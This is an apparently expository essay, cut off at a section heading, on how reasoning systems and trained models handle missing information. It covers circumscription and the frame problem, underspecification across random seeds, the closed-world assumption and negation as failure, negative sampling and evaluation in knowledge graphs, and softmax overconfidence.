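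The same method can explain surprises. Suppose the knowledge base lists a clogged tailpipe, an empty tank, a low battery and an engine fault as the possible reasons why a car won't start. If the car won't start even though the tailpipe is clear and the tank has fuel, the program concludes that the battery or the engine is at fault. Thielscher also allowed for failures that fit none of the listed reasons, and called them miraculous. If a car won't start, and then does start after a wait that changed nothing the program knows about, the program can record the first failure as unexplained instead of reaching a contradiction. It still couldn't have predicted that failure. Thielscher also acknowledged that a standard reasoning system would have to check all the listed obstacles before assuming that none applied, although the default was meant to avoid this.

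The repair also depends on somebody writing the causal arrows correctly. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, considered the rule that an engine can't be running while its exhaust is blocked. If somebody turns the key with a potato in the tailpipe, the rule allows two outcomes. The engine may fail to start, or it may start and blow the potato out. They noted that a potato in an exhaust nozzle of the space shuttle surely wouldn't prevent a launch. Whoever writes the rules has to know which outcome to expect and tell the program.

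### Where the preference came from

Hanks and McDermott had considered Shoham's proposal and an early one by Lifschitz, and had a more general objection. Circumscription was appealing because adding one general-purpose formula to any knowledge base was supposed to yield the conclusions a sensible person would draw. In the shooting problem, however, researchers had to decide which timeline was right and then find a preference that selected it. "The real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion," Hanks and McDermott wrote. They argued that this criterion had to come from outside the four axioms, and that it justified the circumscription formula rather than the reverse. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) later reached mostly negative conclusions about the whole attempt to write common sense in logic.

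McCarthy was surprised that Hanks and McDermott had drawn such pessimistic conclusions from so little evidence. In his reply he suggested that better axioms might be enough, such as ones that treated causes as objects a formula could refer to. Lifschitz's solution of the following year used causal axioms, and McCarthy included them as an appendix to his draft *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987).

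McCarthy was right that logic could express the expected prediction. The causal repair is less arbitrary than a preference for late abnormalities, because "shooting a loaded gun causes death" is a fact about guns that an author can reuse in other stories. But the repair still adds information, and the people who supplied it already knew how the story should end. The fault was easy to see because the original story was short and its outcome was obvious. Hanks and McDermott warned that the consequences of circumscribing a larger knowledge base can be very hard to work out, and may not be what its writers intended.

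## Trained models with the same test score and different behaviour

The axioms of the shooting problem allowed two timelines, and circumscription gave no reason to prefer the one in which Fred dies. Training can leave a similar choice open between models that fit the data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2020) identified this ambiguity as a key reason trained models behave unexpectedly badly in use.

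They define a pipeline as the full procedure that engineers follow to train and validate a model, including the data, the model's design, the training method and the final test. It also includes arbitrary settings such as the random seed, a number that fixes the program's random steps. The seed determines the initial values of the model's parameters and the order of the training examples. Two runs of one pipeline with different seeds produce two different trained models.

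The usual test at the end uses held-out data from the training distribution. A stress test checks some further requirement that matters in use. D'Amour and colleagues use several designs:

- A stratified test scores groups of inputs separately, such as photographs of patients with different skin types.
- A shifted test uses inputs from a different distribution, such as blurred photographs.
- A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes, as when "she" replaces "he" in a sentence.

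### Many models, one score

Let R(f) be the expected loss of a trained model f on the training distribution, which the score on held-out data estimates. Let R_min be the lowest expected loss that any model from the pipeline can reach, and let ε be a difference too small to matter. The best-scoring models form the set

F* = { f : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct models in F*. Engineers often treat these models as interchangeable because their test scores are practically the same. A stress test can show whether the models are interchangeable.

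A different defect arises when every member of F* fails the stress test. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia in X-rays, and its staff use a portable scanner, which prints a label on its images, for most of the sickest patients. If the label predicts pneumonia better than the lungs do, any model that ignores it will score worse than one that uses it. The best-scoring models will then all rely on the label, and they will all fail at a hospital that uses its scanners differently. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural conflict between the training task and the intended use.

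If the label and the lungs are equally predictive and mislead on the same images, some members of F* rely on the label and others on the lungs. The seed may determine which kind the hospital gets. The pipeline could return a good model, but nothing in it favours one. A thousand more test images from the same hospital wouldn't resolve this underspecification or the structural conflict. Resolving the structural conflict requires changing the data or the task, while adding a requirement that separates the models may be enough to resolve underspecification.

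### An epidemic with two unknowns

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard description of an epidemic that has only two adjustable numbers. Let N be the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease and I the number infected. The infected number changes according to

dI/dt = β · (S/N) · I − I/D

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else could still catch the disease, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The first term counts new infections and the second counts recoveries.

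Early in the epidemic, almost everybody can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

Case counts therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. They determine that difference but not β or D separately, because many pairs of values give the same difference. The table gives two examples.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.4 per day | 0.3 per day |
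| D | 5 days | 10 days |
| Early growth rate, β − 1/D | 0.2 per day | 0.2 per day |
| Time for cases to double | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | 15% | 30% |
| Share infected by the end | 80% | 94% |

Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, and testing them on held-out days from those weeks would not distinguish them. But the predicted need for hospital beds is twice as high with one pair as with the other. A program that starts from a guess and adjusts it until the curve fits will stop at some pair near the guess, so an arbitrary starting value can determine the forecast.

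A doctor can find out which curve is right by measuring how long patients stay infectious, because the growth rate gives β once D is known. Waiting also works, since the two curves separate as people become immune, but by then the forecast is less useful.

### Changing only the seed

An image classifier has millions of parameters, so nobody can list all the combinations that fit its data. D'Amour and colleagues sampled these combinations by running a training pipeline several times with small changes, mainly to the random seed. If such a change has no practical effect on the test score but changes the result of a stress test, the pipeline has not determined the property that the stress test measures.

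In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) trained fifty ResNet-50 image-recognition models on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The models had practically equivalent scores on the ordinary test set. The researchers then tested them on copies of the test photographs with pixelation, blur, or altered contrast or brightness. On some of these sets, scores varied between seeds by orders of magnitude more than on the clean photographs. A model's rank on one kind of corruption could also be a poor guide to its rank on another, so the models didn't divide neatly into robust and fragile ones.

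The medical experiments used two research pipelines that the team had validated only on randomly held-out data. One produced models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. On images from a type of camera absent from the training data, these models' performance varied more between seeds than expected from the ordinary test. The other pipeline produced models that recognise skin conditions. Their accuracy on particular skin types varied between seeds, although their overall accuracy was stable.

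The skin result deserves some caution because trained laypeople estimated the skin types from old photographs and may have made mistakes. Each subgroup also has fewer images than the whole test set, so its scores vary more, even between equally good models. In a subgroup of 100 patients, one changed diagnosis moves the score by one percentage point.

Models that predict acute kidney injury can use physiological signals, such as blood test results, or operational signals, which reflect hospital routines. Both may predict injury equally well where the data were collected, but routines differ between hospitals and change over time. D'Amour and Heller found that small changes to the training pipeline affected how much a model relied on each kind of signal, which standard validation had not determined.

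For language, the team used BERT, a Google model that researchers adapt to particular tasks. A contrastive test can present two sentences that differ only in gender and check whether the model links the person to a different occupation. Models from the same pipeline relied on such associations to different degrees, depending on the random seed. A developer who chose a model by its ordinary test score, for example to screen job candidates, would be choosing its treatment of gender at random.

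### Ten copies of the same language model

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with models that generate text in *PolyPythias*. They trained nine new models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and varied only the seeds within each size. Including the existing model at each size, they had fifty to compare.

Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally consistent. Only two of the fifty models were outliers. Both were the largest size, and both had a jump in loss during training. Ordinary monitoring would have caught them, so they aren't good examples of underspecification.

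The individual answers were less consistent. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models with

κ = (p_same − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance)

where p_same is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_chance is the share expected by luck. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5 on the tests they examined most closely. If the questions have four options and each model uses all four equally often, p_chance is 0.25 and p_same is about 0.63. Two models with nearly the same accuracy would then disagree on more than a third of the questions.

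They also measured gender bias and again found large differences between seeds, but they doubted the measurements. Some bias benchmarks are small or contain badly written items, and noise in the benchmark can look like variation in the models. Differences between seeds on any stress test, including those for BERT, could also come from noise in the test.

Seeds also matter when developers adapt language models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) tested five seeds on standard language tasks. On COPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points (a variance of 12.83). No seed was consistently best. This problem is milder because the differences show up in the ordinary test score, so a developer can discard the bad runs.

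### A lottery that the loss doesn't reveal

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives a case closer to the definition of underspecification. Yang and Park trained 278 small language models, identical except for the seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so a model had to work out the geography from the statements. They then fine-tuned every model, training it further on a narrower task. Given four cities, the model had to calculate the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two.

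In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The stress test mixed the two groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

Before fine-tuning, all 278 models had losses within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, the median model correctly answered 89% of held-out questions of the familiar kind. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 models stayed below 20.5%. Choosing a model by its loss barely helped. Only 15 models exceeded 30% on the mixed questions, and just two of them were among the 27 models with the lowest loss, about as many as would be expected by chance.

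Yang and Park traced the difference to each model's internal map of the cities. In a separate version of the experiment, they supplied the true coordinates to the model's internal layers, and accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. Shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. They also trained two poor models to reproduce the internal activity of a good one, which raised the poor models' accuracy to 27% and 28%. Training them to reproduce the good model's outputs did not raise their accuracy, although it made their outputs more like the good model's. Comparing outputs on ordinary text would therefore not have revealed the internal difference that affected accuracy.

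The same researchers found seed differences in the models that van der Wal and colleagues released. They fine-tuned these models on texts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts the model had learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% among models with 160 million parameters, and from 30% to 54% among models with 410 million. The larger models did better, but the gap between best and worst grew from 11 points to 24. With only two sizes and ten seeds at each, this is weak evidence about the effect of model size, and the two outliers whose training was unstable may account for part of the wider gap.

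*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives another reason to distrust comparisons based on one run per size. On tasks that test models on longer inputs than they were trained on, runs with different seeds fell into a high-scoring cluster and a low-scoring one. Accuracy therefore appears to jump with scale if the seeds happen to put a small model in the low cluster and the next size up in the high one. It appears to rise smoothly if both models fall in the same cluster.

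More data didn't remove the problem from image recognition either. D'Amour and Heller report a similar pattern in a larger model first trained on 300 million images, when they changed the seed only in the final stage of training.

Yang and Park acknowledge that the question is still open for the far larger language models now in commercial use. The obstacle is cost, since it would take several complete training runs to learn how much one seed matters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another team trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds but has not released the intermediate versions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which compared three seeds, points out that even fine-tuning is expensive enough that researchers rarely compare many.

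### When the test score is a good guide

Engineers could reasonably object that a classifier with a higher test score on ordinary photographs tends to do better on unfamiliar ones too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports strong correlations between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on shifted data for a wide range of models. The correlations held for variants of two standard image collections, satellite images, wildlife photographs, and a synthetic task of estimating an object's position. On this evidence, the most practical way to prepare for distribution shift would be to keep raising the ordinary test score.

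Both findings can be true because Miller and colleagues compared a wide range of models, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose ordinary scores were nearly equal. Suppose models' scores on the ordinary test are spread evenly between 70% and 95%, and each extra point there goes with an average of 1.4 more points on the shifted test, with a standard deviation of two points around this line. The line then accounts for about 96% of the variation in shifted accuracy. But among models with the same ordinary score, about one in twenty still lies at least four points away from it. The line is therefore much more useful for choosing between a weak design and a strong one than for choosing among fifty trained versions of the strong one.

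Miller and colleagues also reported weaker correlations in some cases, including tissue sample classification and certain artificial corruptions of photographs. D'Amour and colleagues found the greatest spread on this last kind of shift.

In other cases, models with better ordinary scores do worse on shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collected examples. One comes from three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, a task whose training data contain many misleading shortcuts. In question answering, where the shifts were milder, the same line of research found the usual positive correlation between ordinary and shifted scores.

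*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced the reversal deliberately with coloured pictures of handwritten digits. A digit's colour usually went with its label in the training data, but less often in the shifted test. Some training labels were also wrong. When models fitted the training data exactly, including the errors, those with higher accuracy on the ordinary test had lower accuracy on the shifted test. The positive relation returned when the researchers removed the wrong labels or stopped training before the models had fitted them. Whether the ordinary test score was a good guide to shifted accuracy therefore depended on details of the pipeline that could not be inferred from the score.

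*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers engineers a way to check in advance which case they face, based on how often pairs of models give the same answer. In experiments on eight datasets, when accuracy on ordinary data closely predicted accuracy on shifted data, agreement on ordinary data also predicted agreement on shifted data, along almost the same line. When the relation for accuracy was weak, the relation for agreement was weak too. Measuring agreement doesn't require the right answers, so engineers can do it with unlabelled data from the place where they mean to use a model.

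*ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that predict a model's accuracy under shift, and found that they failed on datasets whose subgroups involved a strong spurious correlation, meaning a connection between a feature and the right answer that doesn't hold everywhere. On subgroups formed without such correlations, the failure disappeared, and five of the algorithms ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The hospital's X-ray label creates a spurious correlation of this kind, so the predictions would be least reliable where the hospital most needs them.

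### Adding requirements

D'Amour and Heller recommend specifying stress tests for a model before deploying it. Once a requirement has a measurable score, engineers can discard the models that fail, or change the training to improve the score. This would help with a new camera if somebody expects it and has images from it. Like a written list of preconditions, a set of stress tests covers only what the people who wrote it have thought of, and the results for corrupted photographs show that passing one test may imply little about whether a model will pass the next. D'Amour and Heller expect the process to need repeating, because both the requirements and the world change.

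Another approach builds the requirement into training. If engineers know how the conditions of use will differ, they can give each training example a weight:

w(x, y) = P_use(x, y) / P_train(x, y)

Liu and colleagues explain that the weighted average loss on the training data then estimates the loss in use. In the earlier example of foggy photographs, fog appears in one training image in 10,000 but in one in ten on the coast, so each foggy image gets a weight of 1,000. A training set of 50,000 photographs would contain about five foggy images. A large model could memorise those five without learning anything general about fog.

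When nobody knows the conditions of use, engineers can choose a set Q of possible distributions and train the model to do as well as possible on the worst of them:

choose f to minimise the maximum, over all q in Q, of R_q(f)

R_q(f) is the expected loss of f under the distribution q. One version, Group DRO, takes the distributions from known groups in the data, such as pneumonia patients whose X-rays lack the portable scanner's label. The method protects against the distributions in Q, which someone also has to choose.

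Small groups also make it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several corrections and chose their settings by average accuracy across groups on validation data. The validation scores considerably overestimated performance on the final test and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. In all but one dataset, the minority groups had only two examples each. A model that guesses between two classes gets both examples right a quarter of the time, so a search over many settings is likely to find a model that only appears to be corrected.

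During fine-tuning, Yang and Park penalised changes to the model's internal map of the cities, a constraint that didn't require examples from the stress test. Without the penalty, fine-tuning could reshape a poor map in most models until it fitted the familiar questions. With it, accuracy on those questions ranged from 10% to 86%. Models that did badly on them also tended to do badly on the mixed ones, and the correlation between the two scores rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Many poor models remained poor, but their weakness was easier to see in an ordinary test.

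The penalty needed careful tuning to be strong enough to stop models from distorting their maps without preventing good models from generalising. Yang and Park also looked for a measurement that would identify good models before any fine-tuning. Their best one placed 7 of the 15 good models in its top tenth.

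## The flight timetable: treating what is not recorded as false

A database, like a set of stress tests, contains only what somebody put into it, so anyone who queries it needs a rule for facts it doesn't record. For example, a timetable might list three flights between four cities.

| Flight | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Vancouver | Toronto |
| 102 | Toronto | Lisbon |
| 103 | Boston | Toronto |

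If a traveller asks whether a flight runs from Vancouver to Lisbon, the booking system finds none in the table and answers no. In ordinary logic, that answer doesn't follow from the table. Four cities form twelve ordered pairs, and the table lists flights for only three. Each of the other nine routes may or may not exist, so the table has 2⁹ = 512 logical models, and half of them include a flight from Vancouver to Lisbon. Under the open-world assumption, a system accepts only what is true in every logical model, so it would answer "unknown".

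Reiter stated the booking system's extra step as a definition. If DB is the knowledge base, the closed-world assumption adds the negation of every simple fact that DB doesn't imply:

DB ∪ { ¬P(c) : DB does not imply P(c) }

Here P is a relation, such as "a flight runs between", and c is a list of names, such as (Vancouver, Lisbon). For the timetable, the closed-world assumption adds nine negative facts, which leaves one logical model out of 512. The system then answers questions by ordinary deduction from the enlarged knowledge base.

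A fact can be missing from the table and still follow from it. Suppose the knowledge base also has a rule that a traveller can get from x to z if one flight runs from x to y and another from y to z. No row mentions a trip from Vancouver to Lisbon, but the rule and flights 101 and 102 together imply that a traveller can make one, so the closed-world assumption doesn't make that fact false.

Without the closed-world assumption, an airline with 2,000 routes among 1,000 airports would have to enter 997,000 pairs of airports with no flight between them. Reiter also showed that a system never needs to write out the negative facts. To find the teachers who don't teach a certain student, for example, it can take the list of all teachers and remove those who teach the student.

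### "P or Q"

Suppose the timetable's editor learns that a new flight from Boston will go to either Lisbon or Vancouver. Let P be "a flight runs from Boston to Lisbon" and Q be "a flight runs from Boston to Vancouver". The editor enters P ∨ Q.

1. P doesn't follow, because in one logical model only Q is true. The system therefore adds ¬P.
2. Q doesn't follow, because in another logical model only P is true. The system therefore adds ¬Q.
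3. Together, ¬P and ¬Q contradict P ∨ Q, so no logical models remain.

Reiter used the same two-part statement to show that the assumption can make a consistent knowledge base inconsistent. He also proved that this can't happen if the knowledge base contains only Horn statements. A Horn statement has the form "if A₁ and … and Aₙ, then B", where B is a single simple fact. It may also have no conditions, like a row of the timetable, or no conclusion, in which case it means A₁ to Aₙ can't all be true.

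An observation by van Emden, which Reiter mentions, helps to explain the result. For a Horn knowledge base, treating the facts that are true in every logical model as true, and all others as false, gives a logical model. Suppose the knowledge base contains the rule "if A and B, then C". If A and B are true in every logical model, C is too, so C is also treated as true and the rule holds. With P ∨ Q, neither P nor Q is true in every logical model, so both are treated as false, which makes P ∨ Q false.

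The theorem guarantees consistency, but not truth. If somebody loses a page of the timetable, the remaining entries still form a Horn knowledge base. The system will infer that the flights on the lost page do not exist, and no contradiction will reveal the mistake.

*On Negative Information in Deductive Databases* (Suchenek and Sunderraman, 1990) describes a more cautious rule for knowledge bases with "either … or" entries. The system considers only minimal models, from which no true fact can be removed without violating some statement in the knowledge base. Here there are two, one with only the flight to Lisbon and one with only the flight to Vancouver. The system concludes that Boston doesn't have both flights, and leaves open which one it has. Circumscription uses the same kind of minimising. Applying the rule can take a great deal of computation, because ten independent entries of this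 sort produce 1,024 minimal models.

### A search that fails

Reiter's definition doesn't give a program a way to discover that a fact doesn't follow, but Clark's negation as failure does. A program about a single flight could have three rules:

1. departs ← scheduled ∧ ∼cancelled
2. cancelled ← storm
3. cancelled ← strike

The arrow means "if", and ∼cancelled means that every attempt to prove "cancelled" fails. The program also holds the fact "scheduled". Asked whether the flight departs, it proceeds as follows:

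1. Rule 1 is the only rule for "departs", so the program has to establish "scheduled" and "∼cancelled".
2. "Scheduled" is a recorded fact.
3. For "∼cancelled", the program starts a separate attempt to prove "cancelled".
4. Rule 2 requires a storm. No fact or rule provides one, so this attempt fails.
5. Rule 3 requires a strike, and this attempt fails too.
6. No other rule leads to "cancelled", so "∼cancelled" succeeds and the answer is yes.

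If somebody adds the fact "storm", step 4 succeeds, "∼cancelled" fails, and the answer becomes no.

Clark justified the procedure with what he called the completed database, now usually known as Clark's completion. It gathers all the rules for a fact and reads their "if" as "if and only if":

- departs ↔ scheduled ∧ ¬cancelled
- cancelled ↔ storm ∨ strike
- scheduled ↔ true
- storm ↔ false
- strike ↔ false

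Ordinary deduction from these five statements also shows that the flight departs. Clark showed that any negative fact the procedure reaches follows from the completion. Jaffar (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for Horn programs, so for these programs the procedure finds every simple negative fact that follows from the completion.

The second statement treats storms and strikes as the only causes of cancellation. As with Reiter's successor state axioms, an unlisted cause leads to a false answer. For example, if volcanic ash closes the airport, the program still derives that the flight departs.

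Negation as failure and the closed-world assumption can give different results when rules are circular. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an AI textbook, gives the example "p if p". The search for p never ends, and the completion, p ↔ p, provides no information. Under Reiter's definition, p is false because nothing implies it. The rule "p if not p" is worse because its completion, p ↔ ¬p, is a contradiction. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains that neither problem arises if we can number the facts so that every rule's conditions have lower numbers than its conclusion. The flight program can be numbered this way, with "cancelled" above "storm" and "strike", and "departs" above them all.

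### Why an entry is missing

The textbook's main example is an electrical system whose user reports only the switches that are up. The system may conclude that every other switch is down, provided the user left those switches out because they were down and not because nobody had checked them. A timetable meets this condition if the airline enters every flight it sells. Reiter thought most applications were like this, and gave flights, teachers and parts suppliers as examples.

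The meaning of a missing entry also depends on what people chose to record. Suchenek and Sunderraman imagine a company that keeps a list of delayed orders, so an order that isn't on it counts as on time. If most orders are late, the company could save space by listing the on-time orders instead, and a missing order would then count as late.

Probability gives a way to measure how much an absence tells us. Let p be the chance that a fact is true before anyone looks it up, and let ρ be the chance that the database records it if it is true. If the database never records false facts, then, as Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues (2026), in *BLADE*, derive from Bayes' rule:

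P(true, given that it is not recorded) = p(1 − ρ) / (1 − pρ)

The table shows the result for facts that are as likely to be true as false at the outset, so p = 0.5.

| Share of true facts recorded (ρ) | Chance that an unrecorded fact is true |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

The closed-world assumption amounts to setting ρ, the share of true facts that are recorded, at 100%. If ρ is 99%, the assumption is usually a reasonable approximation. If ρ is 10%, we can infer almost nothing from a missing entry. We can't determine ρ from the database alone, because few entries could mean either that few facts are true or that people recorded few of the true ones.

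How complete a record must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose one patient in ten is allergic to a certain drug, and hospital staff record 70% of these allergies. About one in 31 of the patients whose allergy field is empty is allergic to the drug. A program that read the empty field as "no allergies" would be right about 97% of the time, which isn't good enough for a prescription.

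In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) found that the standard research dataset FB15k-237 was missing boxing, water polo, cycling and at least three other sports from its list for the 1956 Summer Olympics. A closed-world system using this dataset would treat the statement that boxing was held at those Games as false.

### Remedies and what they cost

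A system could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". A program limited to yes and no can't report a gap in its information, and neither can the cat-and-dog classifier when it is shown a fox. *Constructive Semantics for Negation* (Walinsky, 1987) develops a version of logic programming with three truth values instead of negation as failure. But without recorded negative facts, most open-world answers are "unknown". In Reiter's example of four teachers, two have no record of teaching student B. Asked who doesn't teach B, a closed-world system names those two, but an open-world system can't name anyone.

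People could also enter negative facts, but there are far too many to enter them all. The most useful ones, according to *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings through Contrastive Learning with Negative Statements* (2025), are false statements that people might expect to be true. For example, it is worth recording that two large cities have no direct flight between them, but hardly worth doing so for two villages. In the hospital, staff could write "asked, none known" in the allergy field, which takes a few seconds per patient and distinguishes patients who reported no allergies from those nobody asked.

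The third remedy, local closure, applies the closed-world assumption only to relations known to be complete. A travel company could close the relation "flights sold by this airline" and leave "flights sold by other airlines" open. The system could then answer that this airline doesn't fly from Vancouver to Lisbon, but it couldn't rule out that another airline does. A hospital could close its list of drugs in stock and leave allergies open.

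Local closure requires someone to know where the record is complete and to keep that judgement up to date. A timetable that is complete for this summer may have no entries yet for next winter. Leaving a relation open also brings back the need to record negative facts, which defaults were meant to remove. If the list of allergies is open, a program can't recommend a drug until somebody records that the patient isn't allergic to it.

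### Unrecorded facts as training data

Machine learning researchers also use the closed-world assumption to produce examples of false statements. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (1956 Summer Olympics, sport, swimming). Many facts are missing from the graph, so researchers train models to find them by scoring every possible triple. One simple model, TransE, represents the head, relation and tail as lists of numbers, h, r and t, and gives a triple a high score when h + r is close to t.

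Training requires false triples as well as true ones, but a typical graph contains only true ones. The usual procedure takes a recorded triple, replaces its head or tail with another entity, and treats the result as false if the graph doesn't contain it. If s⁺ is the score of the recorded triple and s₁, …, sₖ are the scores of the invented ones, a typical loss is

−log σ(s⁺) − [w₁ log σ(−s₁) + … + wₖ log σ(−sₖ)]

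The function σ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1, and each w is the weight of an invented triple. Reducing the loss raises the score of the recorded triple and lowers the scores of the invented ones. If an invented triple happens to be true, such as (1956 Summer Olympics, sport, boxing), training teaches the model that it is false.

Moon (2026), in *How Many and How Much?*, estimates how often this happens. Suppose the graph contains N entities and records a share ε of all true facts, and that a particular head and relation have d recorded tails. The estimated chance that a random unrecorded tail is actually correct is

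(d/ε − d) / (N − d)

In a graph of 10,000 entities with half the true facts recorded, an invented triple that assigns another city to a country with 200 recorded cities has about a 2% chance of being true. Training procedures commonly use 128 or 256 invented triples for each recorded one, so about five out of 256 would be true for that country. For a head and relation with only one recorded tail, the chance is one in 9,999.

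Moon therefore uses fewer invented triples where d is large. In tests on three graphs with four kinds of model, this method had the best average performance of those compared, and its invented triples included over 90% fewer true facts than when the number of invented triples was fixed. Some of that reduction may come from inventing fewer triples. The estimate also assumes that every true fact is equally likely to be in the graph. If half the facts were recorded, it would estimate two birthplaces for a person who has one on record.

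Another weakness of random replacements is that many are absurd. Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025), in *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, tested how well four models could tell true triples from false ones. Accuracy was 77% to 95% when the false triple contained an entity of the wrong type, such as a country in place of a film director, but only 54% to 62% when the replacement had the right type.

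The more plausible an assumed falsehood is, the more likely it is to be true, so more plausible ones are not necessarily better for training. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) raises this problem with methods that prefer high-scoring candidates. It may also have affected the accuracy of 54% to 62% that Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues reported. They made each plausible falsehood from the model's highest-ranked candidate of the right type that was absent from the dataset. Some of these were probably true facts that nobody had recorded, so a model that recognised them as true would have been marked wrong.

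### Unrecorded facts as wrong answers

Researchers usually test such a model by hiding some recorded facts and checking how highly it ranks them. The reciprocal rank is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/5 for fifth, and the mean over all hidden facts is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. The ranking leaves out other recorded answers but includes unrecorded ones.

The hidden answers to the question about the 1956 Olympics were swimming and sailing. Yang and colleagues' model ranked both fifth, for an MRR of 20%. The four sports ranked above them were water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, which were also at the Games. When the researchers added the missing sports they had found to the answers, the MRR rose to 82%.

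That question is an extreme case. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues trained models on a random tenth of a large graph and scored them twice, first treating everything outside that tenth as false and then using the full graph to recognise correct answers. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 3.94% to 6.98% higher, in relative terms, with the full graph. The first method probably understates performance by more than that, because the full graph is incomplete too.

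A uniform understatement wouldn't matter much for choosing between models, but Yang and colleagues argue that missing facts also compress the differences. Suppose a question has n correct answers, the test omits a share β of them, and the model recognises a share ℓ. They derive the approximation

expected MRR ≈ [ln ℓ + ln β + ln(n + 2) + 0.577] / [β(n + 1)]

If half of 50 correct answers are missing from the test, a model that recognises all 50 has an expected MRR of about 0.15, and one that recognises only half has about 0.12. On a complete graph their scores would be close to 1 and 0.5. With a difference this small, chance can easily put the weaker model ahead. The formula assumes that whether a fact is missing has nothing to do with whether the model recognises it, which is doubtful if obscure facts are both harder to predict and less often recorded.

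Other ways of turning ranks into a score may help. Moon, Kang and Ko (2026) review several in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* and propose their own. They report that it better preserves the order of models between incomplete and complete graphs.

A high MRR also doesn't show that a model can distinguish a possible fact from an impossible one. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (Mashkova and Hoehndorf, 2026) used logical deduction to sort statements into those a knowledge base implies, those it contradicts and those it leaves undetermined. Random replacement produces statements of the last two kinds, and training lowers their scores alike. TransE had the highest MRR of seven models on a small knowledge base about pizza, but in 61% of pairs it scored a contradicted statement at least as high as an undetermined one. Guessing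 would give about 50%. None of the seven models reliably put the three groups in the right order.

Mashkova and Hoehndorf then trained three of the models with known contradictions in place of random replacements. The models put fewer statements in the wrong order in all 12 combinations of model and type of statement, though the improvement ranged from almost nothing to 13 percentage points. MRR got worse in six of them. The method also requires a knowledge base with statements that rule some things out, and many have none.

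Shihab and colleagues built a model that distinguishes true facts from recorded ones by estimating p and ρ separately. They measured calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. On FB15k-237, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.018, compared with 0.045 for a group of five ordinary models. Much of the gain came from a separate part of the method, training on a language model's judgements of which facts are plausible. Without those judgements, the gap was 0.049. They acknowledge that the language model may have learned some of the test facts from its training data, and they claim good calibration only for the sets of candidates they tested.

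The most direct check is to ask people. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020) treats predictions outside the graph as unknown until human annotators have labelled them. Labels are expensive, so the annotators saw only predictions made with at least 80% confidence. Their labels can reveal confident mistakes, but not true facts that the model gave a low probability.

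## Image classifiers shown an object of an unknown class

The booking system gives a wrong answer when a flight is missing from the timetable. The cat-and-dog classifier has a similar weakness when shown a fox, and adding horses to its list of classes doesn't help.

For each photograph x, the classifier calculates a raw score for every class. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. For class k,

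p(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f_cat(x)) + exp(f_dog(x)) + exp(f_horse(x))]

Here f_k(x) is the raw score for class k, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every term positive.

| Raw scores (cat, dog, horse) | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 12, 4, 2 | 99.96% | 0.03% | less than 0.01% |
| 1, −3, −4 | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The three probabilities always add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the classifier can't assign any probability to another animal. Doubling the scores makes the classifier almost certain, even though the scores keep the same order and proportions. Subtracting five from each score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. A photograph that gives weak evidence for all three classes can therefore receive the same 97.6% as a clear picture of a cat. At best, 97.6% is the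 probability that the photograph shows a cat, given that it shows a cat, a dog or a horse.

### Confidence far from the training data

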